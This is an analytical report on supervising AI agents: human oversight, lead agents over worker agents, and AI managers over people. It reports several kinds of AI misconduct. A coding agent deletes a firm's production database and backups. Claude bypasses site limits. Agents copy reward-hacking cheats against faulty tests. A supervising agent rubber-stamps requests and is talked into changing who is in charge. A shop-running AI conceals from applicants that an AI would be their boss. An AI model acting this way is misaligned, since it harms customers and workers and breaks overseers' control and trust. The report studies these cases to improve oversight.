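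*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Human authority worked here, though rather late, because Anthropic controlled the connection and didn't need Claude to comply. But few firms could cut off web access for an agent whose job is to deal with suppliers online.

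### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, says that the deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups. According to the OECD's AI incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), customers lost reservations and records. The disruption lasted about 30 hours. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the company has since recovered its data.

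The agent crossed from a test environment, where a mistake does little harm, into the live system that customers depended on. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is limited evidence about its reasoning, since a language model can write a fluent confession whatever led to the action. But it does show that the rules were available to the agent, and that having them in its instructions wasn't enough to prevent the action.

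Crane was formally in charge throughout. Nobody had decided that the agent should have authority over the live database, but its access credentials worked there, which gave it the power to delete everything. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting company, Railway, allowed the deletion without asking for confirmation and kept the backups in the same place as the live data.

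Crane has an interest in blaming his suppliers, but his point seems right, since a more obedient model would have made the accident less likely. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports one set of tests in which Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18–25% of the time, against 40–48% for Opus 4.6. The tests deliberately created conditions in which the models might go wrong, so the rates are a poor guide to normal use. The difference suggests that newer models are better subordinates in this respect, though they still shouldn't be trusted with the only copy of a database.

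A person watching the screen couldn't have saved the data either, because nine seconds is hardly long enough to read what an agent is doing, understand it and stop it. The decisions that mattered came earlier, when people chose what the credentials would allow, whether a deletion needed a second approval and where to keep the backups. Similarly, a manager's authority over an invoice agent that works overnight depends mostly on the limits she set before she went home.

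### What would show that supervision works

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a claim about a model's safety is only as sound as the test behind it. The same applies to a firm's claim that a person is supervising its agents. An approval log shows that the supervisor approved an action, but not that they would have noticed a mistake.

The firm could measure this by planting errors. It would secretly change a few of the agent's results each day, such as an amount or a delivery date, and count how many the manager caught before removing the rest. It could then change the number of agents she oversees, or what it calls them, and see what happens to her score. To distinguish a catch rate of 37% from one of 30%, with the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of finding the difference, each arrangement would need about

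7.84 × (0.37 × 0.63 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 710 planted errors.

At ten a day, each arrangement would take 71 working days. Several firms could share the work, and if a manager catches almost no errors, a single firm would need far fewer of them to find that out.

The firm should also practise stopping the agent. Suppose the agent can release a £4,000 payment every ten seconds, and the manager takes five minutes to notice a fault and shut the agent down. The agent could pay out £120,000 in that time, even though each payment is under the manager's £5,000 limit. A drill would reveal this delay, and the firm could then cap the total the agent may pay in any period of that length. The firm should also use the drill to check that stopping the agent stops payments already in the queue.

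To assess the agent's own conduct, the firm should count how often the agent went ahead when it should have asked and how often it asked when it didn't need to. Given what Hsu and Arnesen found, the firm should count these in real work as well as in trials. Serious violations are rare, so a short clean record is weak evidence. If an agent completes n independent sessions without a serious violation, the firm can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. A hundred clean sessions are therefore compatible with a rate of 3%, which is worse than the rate in the public sessions that Zhang studied. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the firm would need about 3,000 clean sessions, and it would have to restart the count whenever an update changed how the agent behaved.

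## What happens when AI agents supervise other AI agents

A finance manager with ten agents can check only about 3% of their documents, so she has good reason to put another agent in charge of the ten. But a lead agent costs money to run, and because it often runs on the same model as its workers, it may miss the same mistakes they do.

### How a lead agent works

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that answers questions by searching the web. The lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan in a separate memory, because the system cuts off conversations longer than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It then decides how many worker agents it needs. An early version created 50 agents for simple questions, so Anthropic added rules to the lead agent's instructions. Under these rules, a simple fact needs one agent,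 a comparison might need two to four, and complex research might need more than ten.

Next, the lead agent writes each worker a brief with an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. Short briefs worked badly. When the lead agent asked only for research on the semiconductor shortage, one worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. For the carton dispute, a good brief might be "find how many cartons the warehouse signed for, use only the delivery notes, and return the number with a copy of the page".

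The workers search at the same time and send back condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and, if it decides something is missing, creates more workers or changes the plan. Finally, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

Anthropic's lead agent had to wait for a whole batch of workers to finish, so it couldn't correct a worker that had misread its brief while the batch was running. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a design in which a worker can ask for help by pausing and handing control back to the lead agent. The lead agent then either revises the brief and lets the worker continue from where it stopped, or replaces the worker.

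Combining workers' results seems to be harder for current models than handing out the work. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as lead agents on 400 problems, without letting them do any of the work themselves. Another language model graded how well they split tasks, assigned them and combined the results. Combining scored lowest overall, and the drop was largest when the lead agent had to turn many partial drafts or searches into one survey article or table.

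### What a lead agent adds and what it costs

In Anthropic's internal test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with workers running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. Systems of this kind used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. In a separate test of web browsing, token use explained 80% of the differences in performance, so much of the 90.2% improvement may have come from using more tokens.

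*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving single agents and teams the same total budget, tools and instructions. The table compares a single agent with workers under a lead agent, and with workers that had no leader and never communicated. The changes are relative, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as an increase of about 81%.

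| Task | Success of one agent | Change with a lead agent | Change with separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

On a simple average over the six tasks, a single agent scored 45.5% and a team with a lead agent scored 44%. The lead agent helped a lot with financial analysis because one worker could study regulation and news, another could study company filings, and a third could study the effects on operations, without waiting for one another. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. The lead agent had one worker look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although the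 agent doing the crafting could already see both.

Coordination also used up the budget. Teams with a lead agent took 27.7 turns of reasoning on average, against 7.2 for one agent, an overhead of 285%. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns T for n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

Going from three agents to six would nearly triple the turns, from about 24 to 69. The figure for six is extrapolated from a curve that mixes teams with and without leaders, but it suggests that lead agents, like human managers, can supervise only a limited number of others. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications use the fewest tokens per agent when they have about eight agents.

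Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. In their experiments, a lead agent made results worse on all three tasks above that threshold. Below it, the effect ranged from a large gain to a 19% loss, so poor performance by a single agent isn't enough reason to add more. The models date from 2025, and two of the six tests used only 20 problems for each combination.

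Newer models show a similar split between tasks. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with three existing team methods, using GPT-5.6 Luna. The single agent solved 77.1% of command-line tasks, while the teams solved 69.1% to 73.1%. The single agent also did best at building a software project from a written description. However, the teams did better on everyday tasks, scoring 62.8 to 67.2 compared with the single agent's 62.3, and two of the three teams beat it at research.

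Yuan and colleagues explain this by mapping which earlier steps each step of a task depends on. A task divides well where only one link connects the two sides, because the next worker then needs only one piece of information. Their method creates a new agent only where it predicts a single link. It scored 74.4 on the everyday tasks while reading slightly fewer tokens than the single agent, and came within two points of the single agent on the two programming tests. In the invoice office, matching bills from 40 suppliers would divide well, since one supplier's bill rarely affects another's. A negotiation with the carton supplier would divide poorly because each letter depends on all the earlier ones.

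Teams may also become less useful as models hold more text at once. In the simulations in *OrchBench* (2026), a team's average quality advantage over a single agent fell from 0.302 to 0.007 as the limit on how much text a model could hold rose from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. The advantage remained large only for problems with 100 subtasks, which still overloaded a single agent.

But besides spreading the load, a lead agent can make a model do work it would otherwise skip, which is also part of a human manager's job. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested a single GPT-5.5 agent that was forced to make as many calls to the model as a team had made. It typically looked something up once and then repeated its answer until the budget ran out. On one of the tests, only 5% of these runs used the web, compared with 98% of runs under a lead agent.

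Putting one agent in charge of the others may not improve their work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Some groups received only general instructions to work together, some had set roles, and some had a "CEO" that assigned all the work. The structure made little difference, and the games were bad in all three cases.

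### Whether a lead agent contains errors

Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and that a lead agent held this to 4.4. Both figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. The researchers put the factor at only about 1.1 to 1.3 when they measured it by failed tasks.

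As a rough check, averaging the table's six tasks gives failure rates of 62% for separate agents, 56% for teams with a lead agent and about 55% for single agents. The lead agent undid most of the harm from splitting the work, but it didn't make the team more reliable than one agent. It was best at catching omissions. Agents left out a fact they had already established in 8.3% of cases under a lead agent, compared with at least 15.8% for single agents.

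*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of seven popular systems into 14 types in three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. The categories come from a close reading of 150 logs with human experts, and the full dataset has more than 1,600 logs.

Agents that ignored their assigned role caused only 1.5% of the failures, while poor checking caused 23.5%. Yet in one system, giving the final say to the agent playing the CEO raised the success rate by 9.4%. That is a large gain from fixing such a rare fault, so the change may also have settled disputes that the researchers counted under other headings. Checking the result against the overall goal helped more, raising success by 15.6%. A lead agent that checks only whether each worker finished its part would miss, for example, that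 the firm had paid a carton bill twice. The models were older, and current models probably keep to their roles better.

Agents can also check each other badly in two opposite ways. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes both in teams of agents that estimated probabilities. In one case, criticism from the other agents wore down a correct minority. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones reached a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

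### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested an AI supervisor in a small, real business. An agent called Claudius had run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office by itself and lost money, partly because it gave discounts indiscriminately. For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved Claudius to newer models, gave it better tools and appointed a CEO agent named Seymour Cash.

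The CEO, Cash, set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back on a chat channel. Cash also announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and that every price needed a margin of at least 50%.

Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but the CEO, Cash, also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. A refund gives up the whole price, so refunding one £10 item loses as much revenue as discounting five £10 items by 20%. Someone who counted only discounts would have wrongly concluded that Cash was a strict manager.

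Cash, the AI agent acting as CEO, refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, roughly 89% of the total. In this it resembled an overloaded human principal who keeps formal authority but rubber-stamps proposals, except that Cash wasn't short of time. Anthropic sometimes found that Cash and Claudius, the agent it supervised, had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". The high approval rate doesn't prove that Cash supervised poorly, because Claudius may have stopped making its worst requests once it needed permission. Still, Anthropic thinks the shop may have begun to make money despite its CEO.

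Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic says the CEO, Cash, shared many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Claudius raised no objection and Cash called the idea "brilliant". Neither level of approval caught the problem. Another employee, who was outside the chain of command, then told the agents that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

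Claudius also lost track of who was in charge. During a vote on the CEO agent's name, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for this name, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO, and the project's human overseers had to restore Cash as CEO. Spending limits that get smaller at each level of a chain of command offer little protection if someone can talk an agent into replacing whoever is at the top. The record of who is in charge should be kept in software that agents can read but can't change.

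Other changes helped more. Anthropic required Claudius to research the price and delivery time of each new product before making an offer. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the offers were realistic. Claudius could also see what it had paid for its stock and collect payment before ordering. A second new agent, Clothius, took over custom items such as T-shirts and stress balls, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic attributes Clothius's success partly to the clear separation of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

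Anthropic made many of these changes in the same period, and the employees gradually tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, so the project can't show how much each change contributed. It is better evidence that an AI supervisor can approve mistakes it was meant to prevent.

### Why a second opinion from the same model can fail

Checking reduces errors most when the checker's mistakes differ from the worker's. Let e be the share of bills the worker gets wrong and s the share of those errors that the checker is bound to miss because it has the same blind spot. If it catches a share c of the remaining errors, the share of bills that are still wrong after checking is

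e × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)].

Suppose a worker agent gets 10% of bills wrong and a checker agent catches 80% of the errors it can detect. If they share no blind spots, 2% of bills remain wrong. If half of the errors fall in a shared blind spot, 6% of bills remain wrong, and adding a second checker on the same model lowers this only to 5.2%. Now suppose a single, weaker checker runs on a different model and catches 60% of the errors it can detect. If only a tenth of the worker's errors fall in their shared blind spot, 4.6% of bills remain wrong.

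Nobody has measured s for an invoice office, but agents running on the same model can behave very similarly. In one experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a software project. Anthropic points out that when one such agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make the same one, so what would otherwise be an isolated mistake becomes a failure of the whole system.

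Discussion among agents doesn't reliably bring out what only one of them knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only individual agents held favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. This is a reason to use a lead agent that reads its workers' findings instead of counting their votes, though it would have to combine results better than most of the models in SwarmBench did.

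### Cheating that spreads between agents

A lead agent also affects its workers through the work it accepts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each contained a faulty test, which correct solutions always failed. The agents had instructions to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code that merely produced the answers the tests expected. Most experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

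When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of colleagues' work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated.

The rise from 7% to 94% combines the effects of the sentence and the example. In a later experiment that kept the sentence and varied only the record, one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The increase came from an automatic label rather than a boss who wanted agents to cheat.

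Taking back the approval helped only partly. Even when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68% of agents copied it. Vaid then had an AI reviewer on the same model read the code. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record and still showed workers a way to pass the test. Of the 172 workers who saw the cheat there, 59 cheated too.

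Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated when the record labelled it as accepted. An invoice agent that objects to a shortcut therefore needs to warn the lead agent before the lead agent approves the shortcut.

In one experiment, agents worked in networks of 256. Each saw the work of six neighbours, and nobody labelled any of it as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. None of the agents in these networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. But in another experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's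 notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't. Software agents are easy to replace between tasks, and doing so seems to remove most of the bad influence.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that cheating can distort how a system assigns work. Cheating agents get good scores, so a system that sends tasks to whichever agent scores best will tend to choose agents that cheat. Small models that had learned to cheat also influenced stronger ones.

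Vaid used only programming tasks that an honest agent couldn't pass, and planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results show how agents respond to temptation, but not how often it arises in ordinary work.

### Different models, separate checkers and rules

Giving the lead agent a different model from its workers, to avoid shared blind spots, can lower a team's performance. On the web research task, Kim and colleagues found that teams that mixed models under a lead agent scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. In all three model families they tested, strong workers mattered more than a strong lead agent. The experiment included few mixed teams, and it measured overall success, not whether the lead agent caught errors that the workers' model tends to make.

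Which model a firm picks matters at least as much as how many it uses. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 models play economic games about sharing resources. Models that cooperated well also wrote better scientific reports in teams, even after the researchers accounted for general ability. A firm could use games like these as an inexpensive first screen.

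A checker doesn't always need to run on a different model from the agent it checks. Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, although it ran on the same model as the agents that wrote them. It had a narrow job and could see the code, whereas Seymour Cash had to run a business and hit sales targets. Same-model checkers may do well when they compare work with a stated rule, and badly when they need knowledge that neither agent thinks to look for, such as the law on onions.

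This would also explain why procedures helped Claudius more than a boss did. A procedure requires the agent to look up the delivery time even if it hasn't noticed a reason to. Vaid similarly recommends that a system accept only work that passes tests the agents can't see. Rules also miss problems that nobody foresaw, but a firm can fix a rule once it finds the gap. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises starting with the simplest arrangement that could work, which for many offices would be one agent and a good checklist.

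An office could test which remedy works by giving the same old bills to several arrangements of agents, since it can reset agents between trials, which it can't do with clerks. The first arrangement would have a lead agent that runs on the same model as the workers. The second would have a lead agent on a different model, and the third would add a written checklist to the first. The fourth would be a single agent with the checklist, to show whether the office needs a team at all. Each would have the same budget. The bills should include mistakes that the workers' model has made before, messages from people falsely claiming to be in charge, and cases where a faulty check rewards a wrong answer. The agents would have to work together during the trial, because Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone.

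The office would then count how many errors reached payment and how many good bills the lead agent held. If only the lead agent running on a different model caught the workers' habitual mistakes, a second model would be worth paying for. If the checklist caught as many of them, the firm could keep one model and spend the money on better rules. If the single agent did as well as all the other setups, the finance manager could supervise one agent instead of ten.

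## What happens when people work under an AI manager

A firm that puts an AI agent in charge of people should look at three outcomes, because workers remember how a manager treated them and can't be reset after a failed trial as software can. Compliance is whether workers do what the manager tells them. Performance is how well the work gets done. Welfare is how the job affects workers' health, income and satisfaction. A clerk told to close 60 files a day might comply, but pay several bills twice in the rush and sleep badly. Or she might ignore the target, do careful work and enjoy her job.

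### What Luna controlled at Andon Market

The most detailed case is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs opened in April 2026. The start-up signed a three-year lease and told Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to open a shop and make a profit. It gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. According to The Next Web, Luna manages the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card.

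| Decision | Luna's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the shop | Chose the brand, stock, prices and hours | Signed the lease and helped with permits |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and chose staff | Andon Labs became the legal employer |
| Selling | Takes orders by phone and processes payments | Greet customers and restock shelves |
| Dismissal | Recommended it | Prompted it, reviewed it and carried it out |

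Luna, an AI that ran a shop, offered some applicants a job after one call of five to 15 minutes. It sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when they asked. It explained that the shop being run by AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because this would confuse candidates and put good ones off. SFist reports that Luna hired two people without telling them at the outset that an AI would be their only boss. Luna's explanation makes this worse, because it shows that Luna expected applicants to care and withheld the fact for that reason.

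Luna may also have been wrong about how applicants would react. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 17% more workers still in the job after 30 days. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI. However, a short interview with an AI is a much smaller commitment than working for one.

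Success reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired. For someone working 30 hours a week, that is about $3,100 a year. A difference in experience might explain the gap, and there are too few employees to tell whether Luna tends to underpay women. Andon Labs could find out by giving Luna the same applications with the names changed.

Luna also saw an employee on camera checking a phone during a slow hour, and updated the staff handbook in response. But the day after opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email everyone to ask if somebody could come in. Staff were affected both by its response to a worker's small lapse and by its own larger one.

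### The first dismissal

Luna wrote its handbook six days before it hired anyone, according to TechFeed. Under the attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, the third late arrival would come around the fourth shift, and Luna should have issued a warning then.

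Luna formally recorded six of the worker's 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. Those 11 may include a day when the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Andon Labs says the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. The worker tested Luna in other ways too. Barmann (2026) recounts in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then changed its mind, but the worker went anyway. Another time, Luna told the worker to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

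In August, Andon Labs asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal and advised giving the news in a conversation, which meant that a person had to deliver it (Pirate Wires, 2026). Staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) has a title that makes the firing sound like the AI's act alone, although people prompted the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

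Accounts differ on what happened before the prompt. The Next Web describes months of progressive warnings and extra training. Ynetnews reports escalating warnings under the attendance policy, which is hard to reconcile with Luna having lost track of that policy. According to The Star, Andon Labs says Luna routinely forgave the lateness until the lab stepped in. Luna may have complained to the worker many times without starting the formal process, which would explain why only some reports mention warnings.

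This affects whether the dismissal was fair. A worker whose boss has let 11 of 17 late arrivals pass without a record might reasonably conclude that the rule no longer applies, even though Andon Labs considers the policy clear and most employers would lose patience with that many. A careful human manager who wanted to start enforcing the rule again would normally tell the worker first and see whether anything changed. Ynetnews reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning, then settled on dismissal.

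Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones also chose to dismiss the worker, while weaker ones hesitated. If the replays included the lab's prompt, the test has a weakness, because asking whether someone is "really the right fit" suggests that the answer may be no. The lab could rerun the same records with a neutral request to review attendance, with a request to look for reasons to keep the worker, and with no request at all. The last version would show whether a model acts on a problem that nobody has pointed out, which is much of a manager's job.

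In April, someone asked Luna whether it could fire people. It replied on Andon Market's site that "technically yes, but I wouldn't do it lightly", and that it would work with a struggling employee first. Its behaviour over the following months was consistent with this, but it was less patient about filling the vacancy. Luna had just lost a worker over punctuality, yet Barmann reports that it quickly recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had already missed a scheduled interview.

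### What the workers said

The favourable comments mostly describe a boss who left people alone. The employee who called the job his easiest ever had also told Pirate Wires that Luna was "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal hadn't unsettled him, partly because he had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was more worried that Luna couldn't run the shop profitably.

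Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* interview in which a clerk described Luna, the AI running the store, as a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. He also felt that he was almost running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. When Luna asked him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignored the request because it would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna had given its "STOP" order for the same reason, so he was right to disobey by Luna's own standard. Luna also repeatedly asked him to remove what it took to be a loose coaster on the floor, which was a built-in electrical cover.

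The hostile comments are harder to assess. Ynetnews doesn't name the workers who found the experience "nauseating" and "disgusting" or report what upset them. Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, according to Pirate Wires, so one new or departing employee could greatly change the overall impression.

Visitors' accounts may be better evidence of the quality of the job than any of these quotations. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock shelves while Luna handles nearly everything else. In June, two visitors from the psychiatry division of a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised staff to accept payment. In September, a reporter from *SFGate* had to buy a soda by telephoning Luna, which misheard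 the brand as "lollipop", while a clerk who could have sold it stood at the counter. Staff have an undemanding boss but little power to do a shop assistant's ordinary work.

Employees of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm responded to similar problems with humour. Willison (2026) relays that its AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see Mona's strangest purchases. Under a human manager, they might not have dared to put it up, or might have been told to take it down. The joke suggests that the baristas weren't afraid of Mona, but also that they spent some of their time catching its mistakes.

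### What a staged shop can show

Andon Market shows that an agent can hire people, set their pay and direct them for months. It also shows how a workplace rule can lapse because the agent forgets it, without anyone deciding to suspend it. One clear case is enough to establish that these things can happen, but not how often AI managers forget their own policies or whether their employees would be better off under a human manager.

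Andon Labs also removed much of the risk of working for a bad boss. It guarantees workers' pay, says it will step in if Luna does something illegal or unethical, and promises that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. Fortune (2026) reports that the promise came with the words "For now." Workers who know that humans will review a dismissal have less to fear from disobeying Luna, and they might enjoy the job more than if Luna controlled their income.

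The shop's finances are weak evidence of how well Luna managed staff. By August, its balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, though some of the difference presumably paid for opening and stocking the shop. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs partly blamed Luna's leniency. However, *SFGate*'s reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. With so few customers, a more punctual clerk would probably have made little difference to sales.

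Luna hasn't run on the same model throughout. SFist reported in April that it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8 in its account of the dismissal, although The Next Web still names Sonnet. By December, a photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* showed Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's screen. If Luna became stricter or kinder over those eight months, a change of model could be the reason. A boss with the same name and voice could start judging employees differently.

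Other employers may soon put people under AI managers with fewer protections. In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of its platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, but an ordinary firm using it might not guarantee workers' pay or have a lab reading the logs.

### Whether people obey a machine

*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (2016), by Geiskkovitch, Cormier and colleagues, reports an experiment comparing obedience to a robot and a person giving the same orders. Participants had to rename computer files by hand, in larger and larger batches, for up to 80 minutes. Either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot gave the instructions and urged people to continue if they tried to stop. Twelve of the 14 people (86%) instructed by the human worked to the end, compared with 6 of the 13 (46%) instructed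 by the robot.

The robot clearly had less influence, but nearly half the participants (6 of 13) still kept doing pointless work for a machine that couldn't punish them. The groups were very small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 75%. A robot in a university laboratory also gets authority from the researchers who put it there, much as Luna does from Andon Labs.

In four experiments with 1,701 participants in total, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) consistently found that people followed unethical instructions less often when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one. One of the experiments had money at stake, so the result doesn't rest only on what people say they would do. The difference arose partly because participants saw the AI as having less of a mind. Age and a general tendency to comply without dissent also affected how people responded.

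This is good news about wrongdoing only if people still follow proper orders. Suppose clerks carry out 95% of a human manager's proper instructions and 40% of the improper ones, but 75% and 20% of an AI manager's. They do less harm under the AI, but only because they obey it less overall. The gap between proper and improper orders is 55 percentage points under both managers, so the clerks are no better at telling them apart. The robot experiment and the ignored orders at Andon Market make this explanation plausible, and an experiment would have to include both kinds of order to rule it out.

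An employer might try to raise compliance by making its AI manager seem more human. This could increase resentment. If people obey unethical orders from a human boss partly because they perceive the boss as having a mind, it could also weaken the protection that Lanz and colleagues found.

### Resentment and fairness

In *When your boss is a robot* (Yam, Goh and colleagues, 2022), people who received negative feedback from a robot supervisor were more spiteful towards it when it seemed more human. Yam and colleagues suggest that people think a humanlike robot acts on purpose, so its criticism feels like abuse. For example, a clerk who reads "12 files late" on a plain screen may be annoyed with the number, but she is more likely to get angry at the supervisor if a friendly voice called Luna tells her the same thing.

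An AI manager's apparent gender may also affect how workers judge it. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) put participants in teams of three under a manager who picked the best performer for an extra award. They randomly varied whether the manager was a human or an AI, and whether it was presented as male, female or neither. Participants had no strong preference at first. After the award, winners rated their manager as fairer, more competent and more trustworthy than losers did. Winners responded more warmly to male managers, while losers were more sceptical of female managers, especially female AI managers.

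Each award in this experiment produced one winner and two losers. If a firm surveys staff about a manager's fairness just after bonuses, the answers would therefore reflect who got a bonus more than whether the manager was fair. The firm should analyse the two groups separately. Reporters and Andon Labs routinely call Luna "she", and Cui and Yasseri's results suggest that using this pronoun could make the same refusal seem less fair. However, the experiment covered only a single award, and a worker who has dealt with an agent for a year has much more than its name to judge it by.

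*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports more favourable results from a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. The experiment studied warehouse workers who collect products from lists. For 15 days, half of them received their lists from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and half from a person. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups, but workers considered the machine's process fairer, by about one standard deviation. Those who got their lists from the machine also collected products between 15.6% and 17.9% more efficiently.

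The person and the machine handed out lists by the same rule, so the gain can't have come from better assignment. Workers may have suspected the person of saving easy lists for friends, which they wouldn't suspect of a machine. This fits with the Lego factory experiment, in which people were happy to let a robot assign their tasks. But the experiment with the lists tested the part of management where favouritism is easiest to imagine and explanations matter least. Workers who are content to get their lists from a machine may still want to explain to a person why they were late.

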